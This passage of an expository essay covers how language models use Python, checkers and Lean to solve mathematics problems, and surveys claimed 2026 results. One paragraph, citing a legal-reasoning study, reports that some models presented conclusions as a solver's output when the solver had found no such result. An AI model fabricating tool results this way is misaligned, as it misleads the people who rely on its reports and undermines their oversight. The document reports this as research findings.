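In the first row, one known term equals 1 but the output is 0, so the new term must also equal 1 to make the total even. The same is true of the second row. Both bits of the new term must therefore be on in both rows, and only bits 2 and 5 are.

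The method is the same for any number of known terms, but the work grows with that number. With 255 known terms, about half the switches are on in each row, so the model has to evaluate roughly 4,000 terms across the 32 rows. A single mistake in a row flips that row's result. A model that evaluated each term with 99.9 percent accuracy would get all of them right less than 2 percent of the time.

The researchers tested two frontier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, with a high setting for reasoning effort. The table gives correct answers out of completed attempts:

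| Known terms | Sol without tools | Sol with tools | Opus without tools | Opus with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Four of Sol's attempts with tools ended in server errors. Even if those attempts count as failures, Sol scores 88 percent at 255 terms with tools and 1 percent without them.

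Small models also benefited. Without tools, the accuracy of two Qwen3 reasoning models with 4 and 30 billion weights fell to about chance by 31 known terms. With tools, the larger one was nearly perfect. With 127 known terms, it often needed only one program, while the smaller one needed several rounds of running and correcting its code. Running the code took less than a second. With 31 known terms, using tools raised total token use by at most about 35 percent, and the larger model often used fewer tokens than it did without them.

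A control experiment tested whether a working program helps these two small models when they can no longer run it. After a model had solved a step with 31 known terms, the researchers kept its program and the output in the context, told the model it could no longer run code, and asked for the next term. The model then had three chances to revise its answer. Accuracy never rose above 0.4 percent, about the level of guessing. Seeing the right method and having time to reconsider were not enough for these models. The researchers did not run this control on Sol or Opus.

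Koplow and colleagues present the benchmark as a test of reasoning about problems unlike those in the training data. The random circuits are new to the models, but a model needs to find only one method, and after that only the amount of exact work increases. The collapse therefore resembles the one on the Tower of Hanoi, where models could write a short program for the puzzle but could not complete it move by move. Both results are good evidence that Python removes errors in carrying out a method, but weak evidence that it helps a model find one.

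### Two arguments about what tools make possible

*Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) gives two theoretical arguments that tools let a model solve more problems. The first is a response to Wu and colleagues' theorem that rewards cannot teach a model a solution to which it gives zero probability. Lin and Xu imagine a random oracle, a black box that assigns a random string of m bits to each input and always returns the same string for the same input. A model with access to the box can look up the string, while a model without it has to guess, which lowers its chance of writing a solution that contains the string by a factor of 2ᵐ. For 256 bits, the chance of guessing correctly is about 1 in 10⁷⁷.

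The proof is sound, but it shows little more than that outside information helps. It would also work with a telephone directory in place of the box. A Python interpreter's output follows from the program and its input, so the interpreter is not a random oracle. Even a real hash function, which the random oracle idealises, is an ordinary procedure that a model could in principle work through in writing.

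The second argument is about the number of tokens, and it matters much more in practice. Suppose a solution has to check ten million numbers, and each check takes ten tokens in words. The chain of thought would need 100 million tokens. A Python loop takes a few dozen, and checking a billion numbers instead adds only a couple of digits to the program. In their experiments, Lin and Xu capped each response at 16,384 tokens, enough for about 1,600 such checks in words. They conclude that, for any token limit, a model can carry out some methods in code but not in text.

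This comparison assumes that the text and the code follow the same method. A model without tools may find a shorter one. It can add up the numbers from 1 to ten million with a formula, or solve the AIME problem by counting primes. Python has limits too. For example, trying every subset of 100 objects would take about 10³⁰ steps. Python helps most when the model can't find a shortcut and there are too many cases to write out, but few enough for a computer to work through.

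### The tool or the training?

To test their theory, Lin and Xu used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. They compared it with Qwen3-8B working in text alone on 512 very hard competition problems from the Omni-MATH collection. With 256 tries per problem, the model with Python solved 82.0 percent and the text-only model 68.4 percent. On 15.4 percent of the problems, the model with Python succeeded at least once and the text-only model never did. The reverse happened on 1.8 percent.

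To check whether Python helped only with problems that call for heavy calculation, the researchers had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rate how far each problem depended on a standard algorithm rather than on mathematical insight. As expected, the gains were largest on the most algorithmic problems, but on the most abstract ones the model with Python was still about nine points ahead after 256 tries.

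But the two models differed in training as well as in access to Python. The model with Python had received reward training on 10,000 problems, while the text-only model was the original Qwen3-8B. Lin and Xu also trained a text-only version on the same problems and compared its accuracy during training, but they did not use it in the tests with 256 tries.

Yue and colleagues found that reward training without tools usually leaves the score after 256 tries about the same or slightly lower, so training alone probably does not explain a gain of nearly 14 points in that score. The gain on a single try, from 35.9 to 51.3 percent, is harder to interpret, because text-only reward training often improves single-try scores by that much.

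Without suitable training, access to Python can lower a model's scores. Hwang and colleagues tested two Qwen3 models on five sets of competition problems, with and without an instruction to use Python. With the instruction, the model with 4 billion weights fell from 65.0 to 62.6 percent and the one with 1.7 billion fell from 32.2 to 29.8 percent, although both differences are within the margin of error. Training the larger model to imitate 12,200 solutions in which a stronger model reasoned mostly in code lowered its score to 48.1 percent. Reward training then raised it to 78.1 percent, higher than a text-only Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights (75.2 percent). Here too, no text-only model received the same training, so the gain can't be attributed to Python alone.

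*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) made a more controlled comparison, using matched training data and varying both the number of tries and the number of tool calls allowed. On tasks that required combining several tool calls, reward training let models solve problems they could not solve before, even with many tries. The improvement came mainly from better reasoning rather than better retrieval. This supports Yue and colleagues' suggestion that models may gain more from reward training when they can act and see the result within the same attempt.

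### Three ways of using code

Lin and Xu also read their model's solutions and found three main ways in which it used Python. It often turned an abstract problem into one that a program could search. One question concerns polygons with m sides of length a and n sides of length b, inscribed in a circle of radius a + b. It asks how many pairs of m and n, each up to 100, allow such a polygon for some unequal a and b. Using geometry, the model reduced the question to whether

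m · arcsin(x/2) + n · arcsin((1 − x)/2) = π

has a solution with x between 0 and 1, other than one half. It then wrote a program that tested all 10,000 pairs and counted 940, the correct answer. The geometry was the model's contribution, and the 10,000 tests would have been far too long to write out.

Sometimes the model used code to explore. One problem asks for the largest λ such that, for any positive numbers p, q, r and s, at least one of two related cubic equations has a solution a + bi with |b| ≥ λ|a|. The model set all four numbers to 1, which suggested λ = √3, or about 1.73. It then had Python solve the equation for other values. The ratios |b|/|a| it found for the complex solutions were all larger than √3, and the model then looked for a proof.

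The model's answer of √3 is right, but its proof is wrong. It argued that every complex solution of the first equation has a ratio above √3. However, z³ + 3z² + 4z + 2 = 0 is a permitted case, and its complex solutions, −1 + i and −1 − i, have a ratio of only 1. A correct proof has to use both equations together. The numerical tests had not covered a case like this, and a reward based on the final answer would score the solution as fully correct.

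In the third and most familiar use, the model already has a method for solving the problem and uses Python for a tedious calculation. In a geometry problem, for example, it worked out the coordinates of a triangle and used a program to calculate the lengths and directions it needed. This prevents an arithmetic error from ruining an otherwise sound solution.

Using more code does not necessarily improve the answers. Lin and Xu changed the training to encourage earlier use of Python. The first program then appeared about 1,000 tokens into a response instead of about 4,000, and the average number of programs rose from 1.3 to 3.3, but accuracy on the 2025 AIME stayed about the same.

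### What running the code cannot fix

The interpreter runs whatever program the model writes, including one that answers the wrong question. Suppose the model in the first example had overlooked the word "different" and allowed a and b to be equal. The numbers 3, 8, 24 and 48 would then also have qualified, and Python would have printed 74. Any program the model wrote to check the result would have confirmed 74 if it repeated the misreading.

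Errors of this kind are common. Chen and colleagues examined 198 answers marked wrong on questions about financial reports. In 47 percent, the program used wrong values from the report, and in 33 percent it used the right values in the wrong calculation. Both errors appeared in 15 percent, and 5 percent were in fact correct. Of the programs that failed in Tong and colleagues' experiment, 70 percent ran normally but gave a wrong answer, and the rest crashed, contained invalid code or ran out of time. *UniCode* (2025), a study of programming problems, found that choosing the wrong kind of algorithm was a leading cause of failure.

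A crash is easier to deal with than a wrong number, because the error message enters the context and the model can try again. When the first three programs in an attempt all crashed, the model trained by Hwang and colleagues still reached the right answer more than 60 percent of the time. A wrong number produces no error message. Hwang and colleagues describe models that make a mistake while calculating in words and then copy the result into a program as a fixed value. The final answer is then wrong even though Python calculates correctly.

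Checking the output against a known answer or a set of tests makes some of these errors easier to catch. Others arise when the model translates ordinary language into code. In a question from Gao and colleagues, someone who owns a chair, two potatoes, a cabbage, three fridges and several other things asks how many vegetables they have. Python can add up the vegetables, but the model has to identify them first. Recognising vegetables is easy, but it is much harder to write a program that captures what a contract requires or what would make a drug safe.

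A model can also report a result without running anything. *Know Your Limits* (2026) tested language models on legal reasoning with a solver, a program that determines what follows from a set of formal statements. Some models claimed that a conclusion followed from the rules, or contradicted them, and presented this as the solver's output. When the researchers ran the code, the solver found neither. A record of which programs ran and what they returned exposes this kind of false report, but someone still has to check the formal statements against the original legal text.

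## Proposing and checking: how new mathematics has been found

A checker tests a proposed answer against a standard and rejects any answer that fails, whereas a Python interpreter will run a program even if it answers the wrong question. With a good enough checker, a model that is nearly always wrong can still produce a correct result if it can make enough attempts.

### Why search needs a very reliable checker

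Suppose that one in 100,000 of a model's proposals is correct. A million independent proposals would contain ten correct ones on average, and the chance of at least one would be about 99.995 percent. But a proposal picked at random from the million would still have only a 1 in 100,000 chance of being correct.

The search is therefore only as good as the checker. Suppose the checker passes all ten right proposals and also lets some wrong ones through:

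| Wrong proposals that pass | Wrong survivors | Share of survivors that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 0.1 percent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 9 percent |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 91 percent |
| None | 0 | 100 percent |

A checker must make fewer mistakes when right answers are rarer. Here they are so rare that a checker that catches 99 percent of wrong answers is almost useless, because the wrong answers it misses would outnumber the right ones.

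Some checkers can also score partial progress, which makes the search much faster. Suppose a solution needs five changes to a program and the model finds each with probability 1 in 1,000. The probability of finding all five in one proposal is 1 in 10¹⁵. If every change improves the score, software can keep each improvement and show it to the model in the next round, and the search takes about 5,000 proposals.

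Both calculations take the model's success rate as given. A program that typed random characters would have a rate so close to zero that no feasible number of attempts would help.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

*Mathematical Discoveries from Program Search with Large Language Models* (2023) describes FunSearch, a system of this kind built by Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind. One of the problems they gave it generalises the card game Set. Each card has four features with three options each, which makes 81 cards. Three cards form a "set" if every feature is either the same on all three or different on all three. The largest collection that contains no set has 20 cards. With eight features there are 6,561 cards, and the largest such collection known before FunSearch had 496.

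FunSearch looked for a program that builds a collection. The researchers wrote most of the program themselves, including a loop that goes through the cards in order of priority and adds each one that doesn't complete a trio. The language model wrote only the function that sets the priorities. A round went like this:

1. Software put a couple of the better functions found so far into a prompt, and the model wrote a new version.
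2. An interpreter ran the program and counted the cards in the collection.
3. Software threw out programs that crashed or ran too long, and stored the others with their scores. Functions with high scores were more likely to appear in later prompts.

The model wrote on the order of a million programs before one of them built a collection of 512 cards. Checking the collection is easy, because any two cards determine the third card of their trio, and 512 cards make only 130,816 pairs. The model's weights stayed the same throughout, and all the learning took place in the stored programs. An unmodified text predictor in a loop with a checker therefore found a collection that no mathematician had found.

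AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses stronger models and can rewrite whole programs. Its best-known result concerns matrix multiplication. The school method for multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications of numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven, and applying it twice multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method for 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers that takes 48. It did this by improving a program that searches for such methods, scoring each version on how few multiplications its best method needed. Expanding the formulas and comparing them with the ordinary product confirms the result.

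### Lean as a checker

Answering most mathematical questions requires a proof, and there is no obvious way to score an unfinished one. In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) quotes David Hilbert's definition of a proof from about a century ago. Under this definition, a proof is a list of formal statements in which each statement B is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements, A and "A implies B". Nesterov knows of no mathematician who has submitted a proof in that form.

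Proof assistants make such proofs practical. A person or a model writes the argument in Lean's language, Lean expands it into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. This is a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem even_sum (a b : ℕ) (ha : ∃ k, a = 2*k) (hb : ∃ m, b = 2*m) :
    ∃ n, a + b = 2*n := by
  obtain ⟨k, rfl⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, rfl⟩ := hb
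  exact ⟨k + m, by ring⟩
```

The first two lines state the theorem that if a is twice some number k and b is twice some number m, then a + b is twice some number n. The rest is the proof, which gives n as k + m and leaves the algebra to a standard routine.

Someone still has to read the statement. Suppose its author had typed ∀ ("for every") instead of ∃ ("there exists") before k. No number is twice every k, so the assumption could never hold. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean would rightly accept a proof that a + b is odd.

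Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asks about any Lean proof written by AI. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the theorem as stated? Does it exploit a bug in the kernel? Software can answer the last three. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that kernel bugs have allowed proofs that 0 = 1. But by November 2026 nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one had failed.

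### The unit distance problem

In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI took one attempt to solve the famous open problem mentioned earlier. Paul Erdős posed it in 1946, asking how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with a spacing of 1/5, two points are one unit apart if they are five steps apart along a row or column, or three steps one way and four the other. Each point away from the edge therefore has 12 neighbours at distance one. A grid with a spacing of 1/65 gives 36. Well-chosen finer grids give still more, but the number of neighbours grows very slowly compared with the number of points. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than such grids.

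The model found arrangements that do. Most mathematicians had believed the conjecture and so had looked for a proof, according to a Chinese news report on the result (Nan Boyi, 2026). The model used algebraic number theory on a question in geometry, and even an abridged version of its reasoning is more than 75,000 words long. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems and had criticised earlier OpenAI announcements, said the model succeeded by continuing in directions that people would have judged not worth more time. He also stressed that people took part throughout. *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails* (Hulick, 2026) reports that the result is correct but strains mathematicians' customs for checking proofs and crediting ideas.

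### Ten thousand agents on Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. The official wording allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid, and OpenAI's agents found a solution of this kind that blows up in September 2026. OpenAI released *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) with a written proof and a Lean version.

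This effort was far larger than the one in May. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) describes groups of agents that exchanged messages, ran code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI first assigned them all the open Millennium problems. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, and got a promising result. Staff then moved agents from other problems to the related Navier–Stokes problem and used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to pass useful findings between groups. The effort grew to about 10,000 agents running at once.

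Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's figures. The agents had a solution 88 hours after the first one started, and translating it into Lean and verifying it took another 17 hours. They wrote about 130 billion tokens on this problem, out of 300 billion on all the problems they attempted. Willison puts the cost of all 300 billion at $15 million at the public prices of a comparable model, which makes the Navier–Stokes share about $6.5 million.

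People chose the problem, organised the groups and decided when to concentrate on one line of attack. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes the agents as directed by OpenAI's mathematicians.

Torres summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen which shows that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. Lean confirms that the theorem is true, but this gives readers no assurance about the written argument.

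In November, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced results on blowup without an outside force. With Matei Coiculescu, they proved blowup for the Euler equations in a readable paper with a Lean version. Their written proof for Navier–Stokes was still incomplete when they announced the result, according to Torres. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) notes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that they relied heavily on AI for both results.

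### The October preprints

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer estimate in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that a typical result took 1 to 20 million tokens, or roughly $100 to $1,000. OpenAI says the average was three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which rules out swarms like the one in September. Most results came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta report that Torres cites, so people contributed mainly by picking the problems.

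OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems. It counts 63 percent of the 372 results as full solutions. That is about 234 solutions, or about 6 percent of the problems posed. Another 27 percent of the results solve special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42 percent of the results. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider such corrections normal for frontier mathematics.

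Without a way to tell good proofs from bad, 4,000 attempts with a 6 percent success rate would burden mathematicians. Even a referee who rejected 95 percent of the failures would pass about 188 of them, compared with 240 real solutions.

One paper in the release concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how closely the number of primes up to x follows a simple estimate. For x = 10¹², the estimate is about 37.6 billion and is off by only 38,263. The hypothesis implies that the error always stays roughly within √x, which is a million here. The October paper proves a bound of roughly x to the power 7/8, or 32 billion for the same x. That bound is weak for numbers of this size, but nobody had proved one with any power below 1. OpenAI said the result did not come from its standard procedure.

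### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and VP versus VNP

3-SAT, the puzzle from the experiments on multi-token prediction, requires choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations. Known methods were faster than trying them all, but their running time still grew as cⁿ, for some constant c greater than 1. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the conjecture that no method can avoid this exponential growth. Many proofs that other problems are hard depended on it.

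Two companies refuted the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm with 14 million output tokens and no human input. Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation, and the result has a Lean proof. OpenAI's model reached a similar result independently.

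Fourteen million tokens is about what one agent wrote on average in the Navier–Stokes project, where 10,000 agents wrote 130 billion tokens (13 million each). A major result therefore doesn't require huge numbers of agents. But the token count of a successful run excludes any failed attempts, so it understates how many tokens discovery generally takes.

The new algorithm has no practical use. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's version tries every combination unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The observable universe contains only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Szeider also checked the formal statement that Lean verified and found that it correctly states the intended result, with a somewhat weaker bound than the paper's.

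Aaronson reported in another post, *I've Been Drinking Wine in My Kitchen*, that Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof in November that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem. The question concerns two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. For a 2 × 2 table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 20 × 20 table, each has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ terms, but the determinant's minus signs allow a shortcut that takes only a few thousand steps. The proofs establish that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any polynomial in the table's size. Both proofs have Lean versions.

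### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Alpöge released a claimed proof of the full Riemann hypothesis and a generalisation of it, in about 17 million lines of Lean. Alpöge said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that the only accompanying text was a four-page note.

A person contributed much more here than in October. Alpöge, an expert number theorist, worked with Claude for months. According to Alpöge's account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

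Checkers went through Buzzard's questions in a day. Outsiders compiled the code, and independently written versions of the kernel accepted it. Two comparison programs confirmed that the theorem matched the statement of the Riemann hypothesis already in Lean's shared library, so Alpöge and Claude could not have made the problem easier by restating it.

### What did the checking during the search

These results differ from FunSearch in when the outside check took place:

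| Result | How the search worked | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| FunSearch's 512 cards | A model wrote programs and software scored them | After every proposal |
| Unit distance | One reasoning model wrote a long chain of thought | Mathematicians read the finished proof |
| Navier–Stokes | About 10,000 agents exchanged messages, ran code and read sources | Lean, after the agents had a solution |
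| October preprints | Mostly a single prompt and about three hours of computing | Lean, for 42 percent |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis (Anthropic) | One internal model wrote 14 million tokens | Lean |
| Riemann hypothesis | A mathematician and Claude worked together for months | Lean, plus comparison of the statements |

The unit distance result is the clearest case of discovery by written reasoning alone, and its finished proof went to human readers for checking. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis looks similar, except that the finished result has a Lean proof. However, Anthropic's short statement on its origin mentions only tokens, so it is unclear whether the model could also run code. On Navier–Stokes, agents could run code throughout, but Lean was used only after they had their solution.

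During the searches behind the famous results of 2026, the models themselves had to catch most of the bad ideas, by working through an argument in writing and finding where it failed. The popular picture of a model guessing until a proof assistant accepts an answer fits FunSearch much better. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used up to 64 agents in parallel to prove a 50-year-old conjecture about graphs. Howlett (2026) notes in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* that having agents compare their work is a known way to reduce false proofs. Reward training had probably also taught the models to catch errors.

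Lean contributed to these discoveries mainly by giving people reason to believe them. Nobody could have read 250,000 pages in a day, and few number theorists would have started reading, because most announced proofs of the Riemann hypothesis are wrong.

### Can prediction produce new theories?

Felin and Holweg argued in *Theory Is All You Need* (2024) that systems like these cannot create genuinely new knowledge. They say a language model predicts from past data, so its output reflects what people have already written, and mostly what they have written often. People, they argue, can instead start with a belief that existing data contradict and then look for evidence. In their example, a language model trained in 1633 on every text then in existence would have contradicted Galileo, because nearly all the texts put the Earth at the centre. Similarly, experts around 1900 had good reason to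 doubt powered flight, but the Wright brothers had a theory of what it required. They divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, and ran experiments to solve each part.

The physicist David Deutsch, following the philosopher Karl Popper, agrees that nobody derives theories from data. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch argues that knowledge grows by conjecture and criticism. People guess at explanations and look for faults in them, and those that survive are the best available until someone finds a new fault. Deutsch has long doubted that building better predictors will lead to a machine that can create knowledge this way.

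But the Popperian view also undermines part of Felin and Holweg's argument. If we judge a theory by whether it survives criticism, its origin doesn't matter. A good conjecture may come from a dream, a mistake or a text predictor. Learning from past data therefore doesn't discredit a system's proposals, as long as some of them are new and a separate check removes the errors.

The unit distance problem closely resembles the Galileo example. Most experts believed Erdős's conjecture, and the literature consisted largely of attempts to support it. A system that could only repeat the prevailing opinion would have tried to prove the conjecture, but the model refuted it. This is strong evidence against the claim that a system trained on past text must side with the majority view in that text.

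Felin and Holweg could reasonably reply that a reasoning model is not a pure predictor of past data, because developers have also rewarded it for correct answers. This is true, and it limits their thesis to base models, which hardly anyone now uses for research. Another good reply is that mathematics is a special case. A mathematical truth follows from the axioms, so a system can reach it by thought alone, whereas the Wright brothers could not have worked out how air flows over a particular wing just by thinking. The mathematical record therefore leaves Felin and Holweg's claim about theories of the physical world mostly untested.

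### Is a proposer with a checker enough?

FunSearch literally makes conjectures and exposes them to criticism. Deutsch would probably compare it to biological evolution, which also varies and selects, and which he credits with creating knowledge. The knowledge in a bird's wing enables the bird to fly but does not explain flight. Deutsch thinks the ability to create explanations is distinctive of people, and a good explanation is one whose details are hard to change without spoiling it.

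In FunSearch, people chose the standard for judging results in advance, which was the number of cards. The system could not reject this standard or switch to a more interesting problem, whereas scientists criticise their standards as well as their theories. A reasoning model is less restricted, because it can generate an objection in its chain of thought that nobody programmed and abandon an approach as a result. In the 2026 results, however, people still chose the problems, mostly from lists of questions that mathematicians had already judged important.

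It is also unclear how much these proofs explain. Tao (2026) worried in early September, days before the Navier–Stokes announcement, that a mainly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. The answer has little direct value, since engineers already simulate fluids well and a pathological blowup would not change weather forecasts. Mathematicians cared about the problem because solving it would require ideas they could use elsewhere. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people say of chess and Go. If theorems were all that mattered, one might call any field where AI outpaces people solved, but on Tao's view a certified theorem that nobody understands is only part of the result.

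The aftermath of one of the October papers is more encouraging, because the kind of system that proposes proofs also helped people find out why this one works. The paper proved that certain hypothetical exceptions to the expected behaviour of primes, called Landau–Siegel zeros, do not exist. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how mathematicians posted a series of simpler versions within weeks. Ben Green of Oxford obtained an elegant reformulation in conversation with OpenAI's Astra model and said that "no human originality is claimed". Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate, used AI to shorten a version to three pages. Bryce Kerr, who wrote another, begins by asking an AI model for the new ideas and then tries to fill in the details.

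### Recombining known techniques

A related objection is that the models only combine methods that people invented, and there is good evidence that they do. Howlett reports that the graph proof in July needed surprisingly few new ideas and got a little more out of methods people had already tried. The October paper on the Riemann hypothesis describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. Buckmaster and Alpöge's September proof of blowup for fluids under a smooth force extends a technique by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tao (2026) explains that the technique repeatedly adds small, rapidly varying ripples to a flow. The existing flow amplifies each new ripple exponentially, so that the ripple dominates by the time the next one is added.

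But "recombination" describes how the parts of a proof relate to earlier work, not how the model found the right combination. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten techniques from a list of a thousand, not counting the different ways to fit them together. Almost none of these choices proves anything. Mathematicians who pick a good one receive credit for a discovery, and most published mathematics combines known techniques in this way.

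The objection is more convincing against the stronger claim that AI systems now do everything the greatest mathematicians have done. Évariste Galois explained why some equations can't be solved by a formula by inventing a new kind of object, the group, which later became central to subjects he never studied. None of the 2026 results that people have understood so far seems to introduce a concept as important. The Riemann proof might, but it will take years to find out. Torres reports one number theorist's impression that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

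Andrew Sutherland of MIT gave Howlett a less flattering explanation for some of the successes. Once a problem has a reputation for being hard, experts spend less time on it, so an easy solution can go unnoticed for decades. Part of the models' advantage would then be that they spend more time on such problems. In its prompt for the graph conjecture, OpenAI told the model to work for at least eight hours before considering giving up. Sutherland's explanation is plausible for a short proof built from familiar methods, but it does not explain a 250,000-page proof well.

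### Counterexamples and proofs

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, observed in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (August 2026) that almost all the most famous problems solved by language models had been settled by counterexamples. He named the unit distance conjecture and three others. If models were good only at finding counterexamples, search would explain much of their success, because someone looking for a counterexample can try many objects and needs just one that works.

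Gowers did not claim this. He points out in the post that models had also proved difficult statements, and that "counterexample" is hard to define. For example, Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Formally, this refutes the statement that exceptions occur beyond every number N, since there is an N beyond which none occur. Nobody would call that N a counterexample, because all the work is in proving that the infinitely many odd numbers above it are sums of three primes.

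The pattern that Gowers noticed was real in early August but had disappeared by November. Among the results since August, Navier–Stokes blowup and the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis fit it on paper, because each exhibits one object, a flow or an algorithm. As with Vinogradov's N, though, most of the difficulty lies in proving that the object behaves as required. The Riemann hypothesis and VP versus VNP do not fit, because the first concerns infinitely many zeros of a function and the second rules out every possible shortcut. Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 October results, or 21 percent.

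### Disputed credit

Some of the arguments about credit also concern what the models can do. Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on blowup for almost a year, using Claude and Codex, and had a breakthrough on August 15. OpenAI started its project on September 1 after hearing rumours that turned out to be about their work. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had access to the drafts the two had put into Codex, or had trained on them. In Buckmaster's account, which Willison quotes, OpenAI replied that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer the question about training. In its public announcement, the company said that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. Awan reports that the company later said, after an investigation, that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could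 not have influenced the model. That period includes the breakthrough but not the pair's earlier work. OpenAI also says that the two sets of proofs differ significantly.

If drafts had leaked into the training data, the model would deserve less credit for Navier–Stokes, but there is no evidence that they did. The rumour, however, certainly played a part. Willison suggests that merely knowing an unpublished solution exists might be enough to prompt a search costing millions of dollars. A searcher normally can't tell a one-in-a-million success rate from a rate of zero, and a credible rumour removes much of that doubt.

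Credit for the 3-SAT algorithm is easier to assign. Anthropic reports no human input to its core, and a rival company's model reached a similar result at about the same time. Credit for the Riemann proof is much harder to assign, because it is unclear whether Claude or Alpöge would have found it without the other.

### General relativity from 1911

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915. This test, which the Free Press Journal described in October 2026, would extend the question from mathematics to physics.

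Most of the ingredients of general relativity existed by then. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905, and in 1907 had the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces in the nineteenth century. Astronomers also knew that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. Someone could therefore call even general relativity a recombination of existing ideas, which suggests that calling a result a recombination does little to establish how original it is.

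Mercury's orbit could also be used to check proposed theories, but a wrong theory can fit it. In 1894, Asaph Hall accounted for the anomaly by changing the exponent in Newton's law from 2 to 2.00000016. A propose-and-check search scored only on Mercury's orbit would find a repair like Hall's long before it found Einstein's theory. Hall's explanation is also easy to vary, because a different anomaly would only have required different decimals. By 1911, measurements of the Moon's motion had ruled it out. To prefer Einstein's theory before the eclipse observations of 1919, a system would need criteria beyond a good fit, such as agreement with special relativity and the absence of any number chosen to match Mercury. The transformers trained on orbits also fit their data well without arriving at Newton's law.

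A failure would be hard to interpret because the surviving text from before 1912 is a small fraction of what current models train on, so the system might fail for lack of data rather than lack of creativity. A success would also need scrutiny, because everyone running the test would know the answer, as did the researchers who got a transformer to represent Newtonian forces. They could give away the step that took Einstein years by hinting that the system should consider curved space, or by rewarding theories that do.

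## Tasks without a cheap check, and the case for transformative capability

Mathematics and programming suit these systems because a computer can check a proof or test a program quickly and cheaply, and anyone who repeats the check gets the same result. Much valuable work has no such check. A company may need years to learn whether a strategy was wise, and even then it can't know how the alternative would have turned out. A drug trial gives a clearer answer, but it can't be repeated a million times.

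### What checking costs

The cost of checking matters most in training. Suppose developers want to reward a model for good answers and have it make 16 attempts at each of 10,000 problems. Someone or something then has to judge 160,000 answers. With invented but plausible times:

| Way of judging one answer | Time per answer | Total, one after another |
|---|---|---|
| Run a set of tests | 1 second | 44 hours |
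| Have an expert read a report | 1 hour | 80 working years |
| Do a laboratory experiment | 2 weeks | About 6,000 years |

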